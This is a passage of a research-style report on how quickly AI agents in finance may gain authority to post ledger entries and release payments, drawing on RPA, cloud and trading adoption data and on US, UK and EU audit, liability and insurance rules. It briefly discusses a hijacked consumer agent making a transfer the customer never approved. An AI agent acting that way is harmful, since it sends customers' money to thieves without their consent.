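where p measures independent adoption and q imitation. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.4, for example, 6 percent of the remaining firms adopt when a tenth of the eventual adopters already have, and 22 percent do when half have. If p is zero, the model reduces to the logistic curve with r equal to q.

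Agents can spread through vendors' default settings and through imitation among customers. Default settings can raise adoption regardless of what a customer's competitors do. Imitation probably matters more in payments, because a finance chief will first want to hear that an agent has worked at similar companies.

### Bots that could already post entries

RPA software works through the same screens an employee uses. A script, which the industry calls a robot or bot, might copy an invoice number from an email, paste it into the accounting system and press "post". Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?*, based on a survey from September 2017, lists logging in to business applications and writing to databases among bots' capabilities, and notes that they can run on ERP and mainframe systems. Deloitte had already automated 50 accounting and reporting processes for one European bank. A bot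 that posts entries overnight is in effect at the "execute within limits" level, with the limits set by its script.

Finance departments were letting software write to their ledgers years before AI agents existed. Robotic process automation (RPA) is the closest precedent for agents in accounts payable, and we can compare a forecast about it with later surveys.

In a 2017 Deloitte survey of more than 400 respondents, 53 percent said their organizations had begun with RPA, and another 19 percent planned to within two years. Deloitte wrote that if adoption continued at that level, RPA would achieve "near-universal adoption within the next five years". But the 53 percent included the 30 percent of respondents who had only investigated RPA or built a trial with one to five bots. Only 3 percent had 50 or more bots, and the share with at least six had risen from 22 to just 23 percent in a year.

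| Deloitte survey | Had begun | About 50 bots or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45% | 0% |
| September 2017 | 53%, later restated as 49% | 3% |
| June 2018 | 67% | 4% |
| May 2019 | 58% | 8% |
| Mid-2020 | 73% | 13% |

The 2018 figure and the lower 2017 figure both come from Deloitte's *Robotic roll outs reap results* (2018). The foreword to the full report on that survey, Deloitte's *The robots are waiting*, refers to "near-universal adoption of robotics", but the report's own chart shows that 32 percent of organizations had not started. Deloitte's *Automation with intelligence* then reported a lower share in 2019 than in 2018. Companies are unlikely to have removed their bots in large numbers, so the drop probably reflects a different mix of respondents and a question that covered automation more broadly.

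Deloitte's 2020 report of the same title states that 78 percent of respondents had implemented RPA. The survey had 441 respondents, but the chart behind this figure covers only 320. Those 320 are 73 percent of the total, which matches the share that had begun automating, so the chart evidently leaves out everyone who hadn't. If the excluded respondents had no RPA, the true share was 0.78 × 320 / 441, or about 57 percent.

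The five-year period ended in September 2022. Deloitte's *Organisations are getting closer to their digital ideal* reports that 74 percent were implementing RPA in 2021–22. If that figure also leaves out organizations that had not begun, the share of all respondents was lower. Adoption was wide, but at least a quarter of a sample inclined toward RPA had not adopted it.

The sample was skewed toward companies that had adopted automation because of who answers such surveys. In 2020, 20 percent of Deloitte's respondents were heads of automation, a job found only at companies that have automated something. FutureCFO's *This firm says the majority of execs surveyed have adopted RPA* (2019) reports that 95 percent of the 450 executives surveyed by the consulting firm Protiviti were using RPA or experimenting with it. Deloitte's broader measure was 58 percent that same year.

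The research firm Avasant found much lower adoption. Its *RPA Adoption Increases as Robots Get Smarter* (2023) reports that 20 percent of all organizations had adopted RPA in 2021, 26 percent in 2022 and 31 percent in 2023. Avasant's *Robotic Process Automation Adoption Trends and Customer Experience 2024* (2024) still described adoption as relatively low compared with the other technologies the firm tracks. Avasant says large companies lead, so the share among firms with more than 1,000 employees was presumably higher than 31 percent. Even so, two research firms asking about the same software at about the same time got 20 and 74 percent. The surveys that find agents at 60 to 80 percent of organizations also draw on interested professionals, and they could be too high by a similar factor.

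### How companies came to accept the bots

IT departments resisted RPA at first, and Deloitte describes them as worried that bots would introduce risk into business systems. Among respondents who had implemented RPA, the share who called their IT department supportive rose from 31 percent in 2017 to 58 percent in 2018 and 72 percent in 2021–22. The first two samples were small (32 and 81 people), but chance alone doesn't easily explain the rise between them. Deloitte found that the risk function was still among the least supportive groups in 2021–22.

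A bot was fairly easy to fit into companies' existing controls. It could have its own account and role, like a clerk, and the system would log what it did. An auditor could read the script, check who was allowed to change it and run a few test invoices through it. Because a script processes every ordinary invoice the same way, a few tests are good evidence about a large number of payments. Comparable assurance for an agent may take tens of thousands of payments, based on the earlier arithmetic of error rates.

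The drug company AstraZeneca used a bot to automate work that regulators watch closely. Its safety teams handle around 100,000 reports of possible side effects a year, and the law requires them to follow up with doctors and patients. Before the bot could take over the follow-up, AstraZeneca had to put it through full computer systems validation, a documented demonstration that software does what it should. Deloitte, which presents the project as a success, says the industry had no precedent for this. The bot left a complete audit trail, which the old mixture of paperwork, letters and emails had not.

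In finance, companies gave bots access early but used them for a narrow set of jobs. ICTbusiness' *Robotic process automation can save 25 000 hours of avoidable work* summarizes an undated Gartner study, which found that fewer than a third of the finance departments with RPA used it for financial reporting.

Practical problems, rather than a lack of permission, seem to have held RPA back. When Deloitte asked in 2018 for the biggest barrier to using more bots, 32 percent of respondents named process fragmentation, meaning that different teams did the same job in different ways. Another 17 percent named IT departments that weren't ready, and 17 percent named the lack of a clear plan. Automating a typical task was worth about $50,000, and a moderately complex bot took 4 to 24 weeks to set up. Deloitte concluded that a bot that took 24 weeks was no longer worth building.

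### Cloud computing: eleven years of Eurostat figures

The best data on any of these technologies come from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which regularly surveys firms with at least ten employees. EUbusiness' *53pct of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025* (2026) gives the two ends of the series, 17.8 percent in 2014 and 52.7 percent in 2025. With a ceiling of 100 percent, the growth rate is

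r = [ln(52.7/47.3) − ln(17.8/82.2)] / 11 = (0.11 + 1.53) / 11 ≈ 0.15.

With a ceiling of 80 percent, the same two points give an r of 0.17. The table compares both curves with Eurostat's figures for the years in between, as reported in ECO News' *35% of Portuguese companies use cloud services* (2021) and Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus enterprises keep pace with EU shift to cloud services* (2026).

| Year | Eurostat | Curve with 100% ceiling | Curve with 80% ceiling |
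|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 17.8% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| 2016 | 19% | 23% | 23% |
| 2020 | 36% | 35% | 36% |
| 2021 | 42% | 38% | 39% |
| 2023 | 45.3% | 45% | 46% |
| 2025 | 52.7% | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| 2035 | – | 83% | 73% |

The two curves fit about equally well, so even for a technology that has passed the halfway mark, eleven years of official data aren't enough to tell whether the ceiling is 80 percent or 100. Adoption also grew less evenly than either curve, and a steady growth rate averages over slow and fast years. Adoption hardly moved between 2014 and 2016, then rose 6 points in the year to 2021, when the pandemic had sent office staff home.

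National figures vary widely too. In 2025 Bulgaria was at 17.8 percent, the EU-wide level in 2014. Finland, the leader, was at 79.2 percent, up from 65 percent in 2018. Its slow recent growth may mean that its ceiling is not far above 80 percent. The countries or industries furthest ahead will probably also give the first hint of where adoption of agents will level off.

Large firms are the better comparison for a forecast about companies with more than 1,000 employees. Eurostat's *Cloud computing services used by more than one out of four enterprises* (2018) found that 56 percent of firms with 250 or more employees bought cloud services in 2018, up 21 percentage points from 2014. By 2025 the figure was 85 percent, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). The logistic growth rate was about 0.21 per year both before and after 2018. Large firms passed 50 percent around 2017,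 about seven years before EU firms in general.

### When the accounts moved to the cloud

Buying cloud services can mean no more than hosting the company's email, which is still the most common use. Eurostat also asks cloud users whether they run finance or accounting software that way. In 2014, 31 percent of them did, and in 2018, 38 percent. By 2025 it was 58.2 percent. Multiplying by the share of firms using any cloud service gives the share of all firms with accounting software in the cloud:

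- 2014: 0.31 × 19% ≈ 6%
- 2018: 0.38 × 26% ≈ 10%
- 2025: 0.582 × 52.7% ≈ 31%

(The two earlier lines use Eurostat's older totals, which include the UK.) Cloud services of any kind had reached 31 percent of firms in about 2019, so accounting software was roughly six years behind. ERP software lags cloud services in general by more than eleven years. In 2025, 30.1 percent of cloud users bought it as a cloud service, or about 16 percent of all firms, which is below the level that cloud services in general had reached in 2014.

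Ireland, where cloud services spread earlier, shows a similar gap. The Central Statistics Office (CSO) found that 51 percent of Irish firms bought some cloud service in 2020, while 24 percent had finance software in the cloud. The share with cloud finance software reached 52.9 percent in 2025, according to the CSO's *Cloud Computing*, about five years after overall cloud use passed 50 percent. Cloud ERP use rose from 8 percent of firms in 2021 to 16.6 percent in 2025.

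Banks have been even slower with their core systems, the software that holds accounts and balances. PYMNTS's *Banks Add AI Agents, Keep Their 40-Year-Old Cores* (2026) reports that many still run cores up to 40 years old, because a full replacement can take years and cost millions.

Accounting software has lagged in moving to the cloud partly because switching takes so much work. A company has to transfer years of records and retrain its staff, so it often waits until the old system needs replacing anyway. An agent that works inside the existing system avoids most of this work. Companies are also reluctant to trust a new arrangement with their most important records, and agents face plenty of that reluctance too. Agents need even more trust than cloud suppliers did, because a supplier that stores a company's ledger has no authority to post entries in it.

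### Automated trading: machines with authority over money

Trading computers do have that authority. The New York Stock Exchange began carrying orders to its floor electronically in 1976, and by the mid-1980s investment firms were using programs to generate whole baskets of orders. The most widely quoted figures for recent decades come from the consultancy TABB Group and cover high-frequency trading, in which computers place and cancel orders within fractions of a second. High-frequency trading rose from about 20 percent of US share trading in 2005 to about 60 percent in 2009, then settled at around half. These figures exclude other kinds of automated trading, so the total share of computer-generated orders was higher.

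Automated trading spread even faster in the currency market once it was allowed. EBS, a large electronic market where banks trade currencies with one another, began accepting orders directly from computers in 2003. Alain Chaboud, a Federal Reserve economist, and colleagues found in *Rise of the Machines* that by the end of 2007, a computer was on at least one side of about 60 percent of euro–dollar trading.

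The 60 percent figure counts every trade with a computer on at least one side, so it is higher than the share of orders that computers placed. If computers placed a share x of the orders on each side, and orders met at random, the share of trades with at least one computer would be 1 − (1 − x)². For that to equal 0.6, x must be about 37 percent. That is still a large share for computers to reach in under five years in one of the world's biggest markets.

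Automated trading may be a guide to agents because firms let machines trade large sums unsupervised, within set limits, and kept doing so after expensive failures. The controls also came late. The US market access rule under which the SEC punished Knight Capital dates from 2010, when computers already did most of the trading. Companies may likewise let agents make payments before anyone has settled how to supervise them.

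But traders had a reason to hurry that accounts departments lack. A price can move in a thousandth of a second, so a firm that waited for a person to approve each order would lose to one that didn't. A supplier that allows 30 days for payment doesn't mind if a clerk takes an extra day to approve it. A bad trade also seldom loses the full amount, whereas a payment to a fraudster can.

The trading series also measure volume, so they don't show what share of firms have automated. A few very active firms can account for most of the volume. If 5 of 100 firms automate and those 5 do 60 percent of the trading, the automated share is 60 percent even though 95 firms still trade by hand.

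### From first use to half of firms, and to the core

The next table shows how long each technology took to go from early commercial use to use by half of firms or, for trading, to half of volume. It also shows the further delay before the technology reached core financial systems. The starting dates are approximate. Companies such as Blue Prism began selling RPA software in the early 2000s, though the name caught on only around 2012. Amazon began renting out computing power and storage in 2006.

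| Technology | Start | First use to half | Delay before core systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPA, Deloitte's respondents | Early 2000s | 15 years or more | Little or none |
| RPA, Avasant's organizations | Early 2000s | Over 20 years (31% in 2023) | Little or none |
| Cloud, all EU firms | 2006 | About 18 years | 6 years for accounting, over 11 for ERP |
| Cloud, large EU firms | 2006 | About 11 years | Unknown |
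| High-frequency trading, US shares | Mid-1980s | Over 20 years | None |
| Computer trading on EBS | 2003 | Under 5 years | None |

Hardly anyone used the technology for much of the first interval, and the interval's length depends on what counts as first use. Counting RPA from 2012 would cut its first interval from 15 years to about five. Growth rates avoid this problem because they describe only the period when adoption is rising. The rates below assume a ceiling of 100 percent. The last column shows how long a technology growing at rate r takes to go from 10 to 50 percent, which is ln(9)/r.

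| Series | Period | r | Years from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services, all EU firms | 2014–2025 | 0.15 | 15 |
| Cloud accounting software, all EU firms | 2014–2025 | 0.18 | 12 |
| Cloud services, large EU firms | 2014–2025 | 0.21 | 10 |
| RPA, Avasant's organizations | 2021–2023 | 0.29 | 7 |
| High-frequency trading, US shares | 2005–2009 | 0.45 | 5 |
| AI of any kind, all EU firms | 2024–2025 | 0.51 | 4 |

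Cloud accounting software started late but has since grown slightly faster than cloud services as a whole. A late start by finance departments is therefore a poor reason to expect slow adoption once they begin.

The AI figure comes from Eurostat, which found that the share of EU firms using AI rose from 13 to 20 percent in a year. Cloud services took far longer to make a similar gain. But the AI figure covers only one year and mostly reflects firms using AI to analyze text or generate pictures and writing, which doesn't require write access. The finance departments in Gartner's data had an even higher growth rate, 0.86, before it fell almost to zero.

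### Whether agents will spread faster

Companies can add agents without replacing their existing systems. The same PYMNTS report describes a plan by Sutherland and FlowX.AI to run more than 220 ready-made agents on top of banks' old core systems. If that works, a bank could have an agent changing account records years before it replaces the system that holds them, and the eleven-year lag in cloud ERP would be a poor guide to how soon agents get write access.

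Agents should also cope better with variation between documents, the problem that slowed RPA most. An RPA script fails when one office puts the invoice number in a different box, so every variation needs more programming, but a language model can usually find the number wherever it is. Setting up an agent for a $50,000 task may take days where a bot took months, which would make many more tasks worth automating. Agents can also keep improving after a company buys them, as the rising scores on Mercor's accounting test suggest, whereas an RPA bot could do only what somebody had programmed it to do.

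But an agent's flexibility also makes its behavior harder to predict. AstraZeneca could validate its bot because the bot would keep doing the same thing. An agent may treat two similar invoices differently, and when the vendor moves it to a new model, some of the earlier test results no longer apply. The people who approve the controls then have to repeat work that, with RPA, was largely finished once the script was written. Risk teams were still lukewarm about bots after years of use, and they have better reason to hesitate over agents.

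Old core systems could also be an obstacle, even if nobody has to replace them. Some may have only a few broad roles, so an agent that can update an address could also change a bank account number. The company would then have to enforce narrower limits in a separate layer between the agent and the core. Kastle, another company whose agents work on top of old cores, seems to be doing something similar. Its chief executive told PYMNTS that banks widen an agent's access only as its performance warrants, and gave the example of a debt-collection agent that can process a payment but cannot reverse one. Presumably reversals are off limits because they send money out.

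RPA's history also shows that good results don't guarantee fast growth. Companies in the 2017 survey that had scaled up their bots reported earning back the cost in about a year, and most users said the bots had met their expectations for accuracy and compliance. Three years later, 13 percent of Deloitte's respondents had more than 50 automations.

Which side is right depends mostly on what the bottleneck is. With RPA, companies gave permission fairly easily and then struggled to build enough bots. Agents are quick to set up but hard to vouch for, so permission is likely to be the bottleneck instead. Uses that need little vouching, such as drafting entries or submitting them for a clerk's approval, should spread faster than RPA did. The spread of unsupervised payments will depend on how quickly companies and vendors can collect evidence that auditors accept. For those payments, the adoption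 rates for RPA and for cloud services at large firms are better guides than the rate for AI in general.

A growth rate between 0.2 and 0.5 is reasonable for the worked estimate. Approved actions and operational systems belong toward the top of that range, and unsupervised payments toward the bottom. An event like the opening of EBS could push the rate for payments well above the range. The closest equivalent for agents would be a large ERP vendor offering payments within limits as a standard setting to customers who already have the software, supplier records and bank connections in place.

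## Law, audit and liability: what the rules require before an agent may act

No major US, UK or EU rule on company accounts or payments forbids an AI agent from posting an entry or releasing a payment without a person's approval. Most allow it on conditions, and some don't address agents. The rules affect the pace of adoption mainly by requiring proof and determining who pays when something goes wrong.

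| Rule | What it covers | An agent acting without approval of each item |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 404 | Financial reporting by US-listed companies | Permits, if controls over the agent work |
| Model-risk guidance of April 2026 | Mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets | Silent: leaves agentic AI out |
| Regulation E | Electronic transfers from US consumers' accounts | Silent on agents, but limits the consumer's losses |
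| Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A | US business transfers | Permits, under a security procedure agreed with the bank |
| Second Payment Services Directive | Electronic payments in the EU | Permits, if the payer passes authentication or an exemption applies |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Software at EU financial firms | Permits, if the firm tests and approves changes |
| Senior managers regime | UK financial firms | Permits, with a named executive accountable |
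| EU AI Act | Listed high-risk uses of AI | Silent on ordinary bookkeeping and payments |

### Posting entries at a listed company

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's management to assess each year whether its internal control over financial reporting is effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on it. Neither duty requires a person to look at every entry. A 1977 provision of US securities law applies more directly to agents. It requires a company's controls to give reasonable assurance that transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization". A standing rule to pay matched invoices of up to $5,000 from approved suppliers is a general authorization, so letting an agent "execute within limits" fits the statute. An unrestricted agent fits the statute poorly because management has set no rule for it to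 follow.

Auditors look for material weaknesses, which are gaps in control that leave a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going uncaught. To decide what is material, they often start from about 5 percent of pre-tax profit. If the company whose agent pays its 6,000 smallest invoices, worth $14.4 million a year, earns $60 million before tax, an error becomes material at about $3 million. More than a fifth of the money the agent pays would have to be paid wrongly without anyone noticing to reach that amount. If the agent paid all $600 million of the year's invoices, half of one percent would be enough. Journal entries need their own limits, since a single wrong entry at month-end can change profit by $3 million without any money leaving the bank.

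The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, has no standard or staff guidance specific to AI, according to Fieldguide, which sells audit software. Its general standards still apply. PCAOB's *Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* refers to auditors' duty to understand how a company's transactions are "initiated, authorized, processed, recorded, and reported". For an agent, that means finding out which account it used, who set its limits and whether it stayed within them. The board's inspectors have paid more attention to auditors' own use of AI. CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit* describes inspection findings against firms that used AI to flag unusual journal entries but did not document how they had calibrated it.

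Under a general PCAOB rule, an auditor who has tested a fully automated control can rely on that test in later years if the program hasn't changed and the company controls changes to it well. An RPA script can meet those conditions for years, but an agent that keeps moving to new models will probably need testing every year. Many listed companies may therefore raise an agent's limits about once a year, after a successful audit, rather than monthly.

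The SEC does not plan detailed rules for AI in financial reporting. Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said in June that the pace of change made it hard to write anything "prescriptive or definitive" (Ho, 2026, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*). His office would probably issue reminders instead. Among other things, Dusza asked whether managers know what AI their outside service providers use, and how often they update their risk assessments now that employees at every level build their own tools.

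In the meantime, companies rely on a framework from COSO, a committee of accounting and auditing bodies. Most US-listed companies use this framework for their yearly assessment. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies its 17 principles to eight types of AI use and sets minimum controls for them. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* summarizes the guidance as calling for companies to scale review, approval and segregation of duties to the risk of each use. A company can cite that to justify skipping approval of small, routine payments, but would struggle to justify the same for an agent that posts large month-end adjustments.

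Some agents may gain access to the ledger without this scrutiny. CAQ's *Audit Committee Insights* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for Audit Quality, warns of "invisible AI" that arrives inside ERP software and influences how work is routed and reviewed. It suggests that audit committees ask where automation may be weakening segregation of duties. The newsletter also covers an SEC proposal to raise the threshold for requiring an outside audit of controls to $2 billion in public float, the value of a company's shares held by outside investors. Management at companies below the threshold would still have to assess their controls. An advisory council at the Center considers the change too broad. If the SEC adopts it, many mid-sized companies could give an agent posting rights without having to persuade an auditor that their controls work.

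### Software changes and customer records

Sarbanes-Oxley also covers operational systems that feed the accounts. For example, auditors check how a company changes its billing software, and usually expect someone other than the developer to approve a release. An agent that wrote and released its own change to that software would fail the check. The audit would not cover the same agent's changes to the marketing site, because the site does not feed the accounts.

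Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to ensure that all changes to their systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified". The act does not explicitly require a human to approve the changes. Supervisors also do not directly oversee the companies that mainly build AI models. Diagrid's *The 2026 Compliance Checklist for AI Agents in Banking* (2026) notes that when EU authorities named the first critical technology suppliers in November 2025, the list included Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and Microsoft but no specialist model developer.

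No comparable rule covers a retailer's stock levels or delivery addresses, apart from general data protection law. This is another reason agents gained authority over operational systems first.

### Banks' own agents

Under guidance from their regulators, US banks test and document the models they use for lending and fraud detection. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on April 17, replaced the 2011 version. The OCC, which supervises national banks, said the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving."

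The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises that the agencies' general expectations on risk management still apply despite the omission. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, only for poor risk management linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. Banks are therefore free to experiment but can't be sure what an examiner will accept. A large bank will probably keep approvals in place for payments, because it has more to lose from a bad examination than from waiting a year.

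Other authorities are filling the gap. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examiners. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026). Banking regulators are stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026). *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that regulators in the US and Europe are also examining whether banks could recover from a serious disruption.

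The UK relies on existing rules. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were working with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) as they prepared to try agents with retail customers. According to CeFPro, the FCA planned to hold executives to account under the senior managers regime, which makes named individuals answerable for parts of a firm, and the consumer duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for customers.

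The Mills Review, a June 2026 FCA report led by executive director Sheldon Mills, predicts that that approach will need adapting. CIO Dive quotes Mills as writing that when AI moves "from recommending to acting", risks spread from single firms to the whole system. The review commits the FCA to monitoring the shift to autonomous AI and adapting its framework. It also sets the FCA a goal of using agents in its own supervision, and does not propose a ban on unsupervised action. A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the Bank of England and its supervisory arm are also prioritising AI in their talks with firms in 2026.

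### When a consumer's agent pays the wrong person

US law caps a consumer's losses from unauthorized electronic transfers. Under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, the cap is $50 if the customer reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss, and usually $500 after that. A transfer counts as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer made it "without actual authority" and the consumer gained nothing from it. If the consumer gave someone the login or card, that person's transfers are not covered until the consumer tells the bank to stop them.

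Suppose a customer gives an agent a bank login and asks it to pay the plumber $400. If the agent pays a different plumber, the customer probably bears the loss because they handed over the login. If the customer had already told the bank to block the agent, the bank probably bears the loss. The hardest case is a hijacked agent. Digital Transactions (2026) describes one that makes a large transfer the customer neither approved nor refused, in a session that looks normal to the bank, and concludes that there is no established framework for dividing the loss. The customer can argue that the hijacker never had authority, and the bank can argue that the customer gave the agent access.

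Lawyers disagree about whether existing protections make banks liable for agents' mistakes. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns banks that they may have to cover the losses, whereas the Consumer Bankers Association doubts that the protections clearly apply to agents. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that attorneys expect litigation.

Banks have started to set out in contracts who is responsible for an AI agent's transactions. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced that, from November 24, requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The bank may also block such tools. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes stronger wording from the agreement itself, which treats an agent's transactions as authorized by the customer "without further verification".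 The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that other large US banks are making similar changes.

A contract can't fully settle who bears the loss, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 voids any agreement in which a consumer waives rights granted by the act. If a court decides that a transfer made by someone who hijacked the agent is unauthorized, the bank has to absorb the loss whatever its contract says. The contract matters more when the customer's own agent misunderstood an instruction.

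On December 7, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) relayed a report that regulators were examining whether lenders were unfairly trying to hold customers liable for AI agent losses. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) identified California as one of those regulators. Orrick's *Chopra says new California consumer protection agency will investigate AI* (2026) describes an earlier plan, from August, to investigate how businesses deploy AI. The plan came from Rohit Chopra, a former head of the federal consumer finance regulator who now runs the California agency.

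### When a company's own agent pays the wrong supplier

Regulation E doesn't protect businesses. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted, governs most of their transfers. A company and its bank agree on a security procedure, such as a digital key plus a confirmation code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the company generally bears the loss from a payment it never authorized. The company can avoid this loss by proving that the thief got in without help from anyone it trusted with payments and without using anything it controlled.

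Giving an agent its own credentials makes the company's legal position simpler but worse. Because the company gave the agent the power to pay, a mistaken payment normally counts as authorized, and the bank owes nothing. The company also can't disown a contract merely because software made it. A US law passed in 2000 gives legal effect to the acts of "electronic agents" when those acts are attributable to the person they bind. AI4FIs' *The Joy of Liability* (2026), a newsletter, reports a New York federal ruling that an organization can't blame its AI for a process it chose to delegate. The company might still recover something from the agent's vendor, depending on their contract.

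Under Article 4A, a company can instruct its bank in writing not to accept payments above, say, $5,000 from the agent's account, a limit the agent can't change. If a hijacker then sends $50,000 and the bank lets it through, the bank can't rely on the security procedure to pass the loss on to the company.

EU law makes unsupervised payments harder. Under the Second Payment Services Directive, a bank must apply strong customer authentication when a customer makes an electronic payment. The customer must supply two of three things: something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) and something they are (a fingerprint). For online payments, the resulting authentication code must also be specific to the amount and the payee. A consumer's agent in the EU therefore works at "execute with approval" by default.

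Banks may skip this step in some cases, including online payments of up to €30, subject to a limit on their running total or number, payments to payees the customer has listed as trusted, and repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. The most important exemption for company agents covers dedicated corporate payment systems, if the national regulator accepts that they are at least as secure without it. A company whose ERP software sends payment files to its bank through such a system could let an agent release those files within limits.

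An EU bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment, and the customer bears at most €50 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the bank did not require strong authentication, the customer bears nothing unless they acted fraudulently. A bank that waives authentication for agents therefore takes on the fraud risk and has good reason to do so sparingly. Business customers can agree to give up much of this protection. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 to replace the current payment services directive with a new regulation, so the details may change.

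### Treasury agents that act alike

A company's treasury agent can follow every rule and still add to a wider problem. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, warned of this in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026). Agents with similar models, data and goals could all move cash or cut their exposure to the same bank at once, or delay payments together to preserve cash. If company A waits for money from B, B from C and C from A, nobody pays, even though each could have paid if the money had kept moving.

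A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose each of N agents moves cash in or out of a market each day by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and any two agents' choices have correlation ρ. The standard deviation of their combined flow is

σ × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ).

If 10,000 agents each move money independently with a standard deviation of $1 million, their combined flow is typically about $100 million, because most of the moves cancel out. A correlation of just 0.01 raises that to $1 billion, and 0.1 raises it to $3.2 billion. Human treasurers also copy one another, so the effect of agents depends on how much they would add to the existing correlation.

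The warning is not a rule, and it does not address permission levels. PYMNTS concludes from it that finance chiefs will need limits, escalation triggers and human checkpoints. Checkpoints help only if people sometimes disagree with the agent. If 10,000 treasurers approve the same recommendation on the same morning, the payments bunch up just as they would without approval.

### What insurance policies cover

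If a company's agent pays a forged invoice, the company's crime policy may not cover the loss. A widely used US form covers a fraudulent payment instruction that someone else sent to the bank "without your knowledge or consent". That wording covers a hacker who impersonates the company, but it doesn't easily cover an instruction that the company's own agent sent, with the company's permission, after a criminal fooled it. Companies can buy extra cover for payments made under deception, usually with a lower limit and often on condition that someone phones the supplier to verify new bank details. If an agent pays without that call, the company could be uninsured. Crime insurance doesn't cover mistakes such as paying the same invoice twice, because they aren't fraud.

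Some insurers now explicitly exclude AI. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has drafted an exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that applies to claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Under that wording, directors sued by shareholders over an agent's losses would have no cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard forms for US insurers, has also offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so the change matters more for an agent that controls a warehouse than for one that pays bills.

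American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in standard insurance policies. The report also found that US lawsuits over generative AI rose 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, though few people used the technology in 2021. For now, a company that lets an agent pay within limits should assume it is insuring itself, which is another reason to keep the limits low.

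### Whether the EU AI Act reaches finance agents

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses it lists as high-risk. The list does not include paying suppliers, posting entries or issuing refunds. It includes assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons, so an agent that sets credit terms for a business customer is not covered. It also includes deciding on promotions or dismissals, but not paying salaries a manager has already set. Among operational systems, the list covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

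The EU AI Act requires high-risk agents to be designed so that people can oversee, override and stop them. An agent working within limits can meet this requirement without a person approving each action. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices. Under the act, these dates probably give a finance chief no reason to delay a payables agent.

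### Would clearer rules speed adoption?

Liability rules might speed the adoption of agents, as they may have done for electronic payments. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 with giving people the confidence to move from paper to electronic payments, because they knew how much they could lose. The absence of similar rules for agents seems to be holding some banks back. AI4FIs reports that JPMorgan's payments team described itself as "pretty quiet" on agent purchases until someone sets up the liability arrangements. Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) quotes Bill Foster, a member of Congress, worrying about legal certainty when an agent's payment goes wrong.

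But a clear rule can also slow adoption if it puts the loss on a party that can refuse to take part. If California made banks pay for the errors of agents they didn't choose and can't inspect, their cheapest response would be to block those agents. Banks could accept the 1978 act partly because they issued the cards and PINs. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorized. Making customers liable for payments within their stated limits and banks liable for payments outside them would work only if banks could check those limits before paying.

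The liability argument is weakest for companies' own agents. US law has long been fairly clear that a company pays for its own software's mistakes, so uncertain liability can't explain much of why only about 4 percent of large organizations seem to let agents pay or post entries within limits. New liability rules would therefore do more for customers' agents than for agents that pay suppliers, where audit evidence and working controls matter more.

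### A calendar of decisions

Several of the decisions most likely to affect permissions have no date yet. For instance, the CAQ (2026) reports that the PCAOB was taking comments on its future standards until August 7, 2026, but any new standard would take much longer. According to Fieldguide, the amended rules on audit evidence apply to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so most companies will first be audited under them in audits that finish in early 2027.

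| Date | Decision or event | Likely effect on agents' authority |
|---|---|---|
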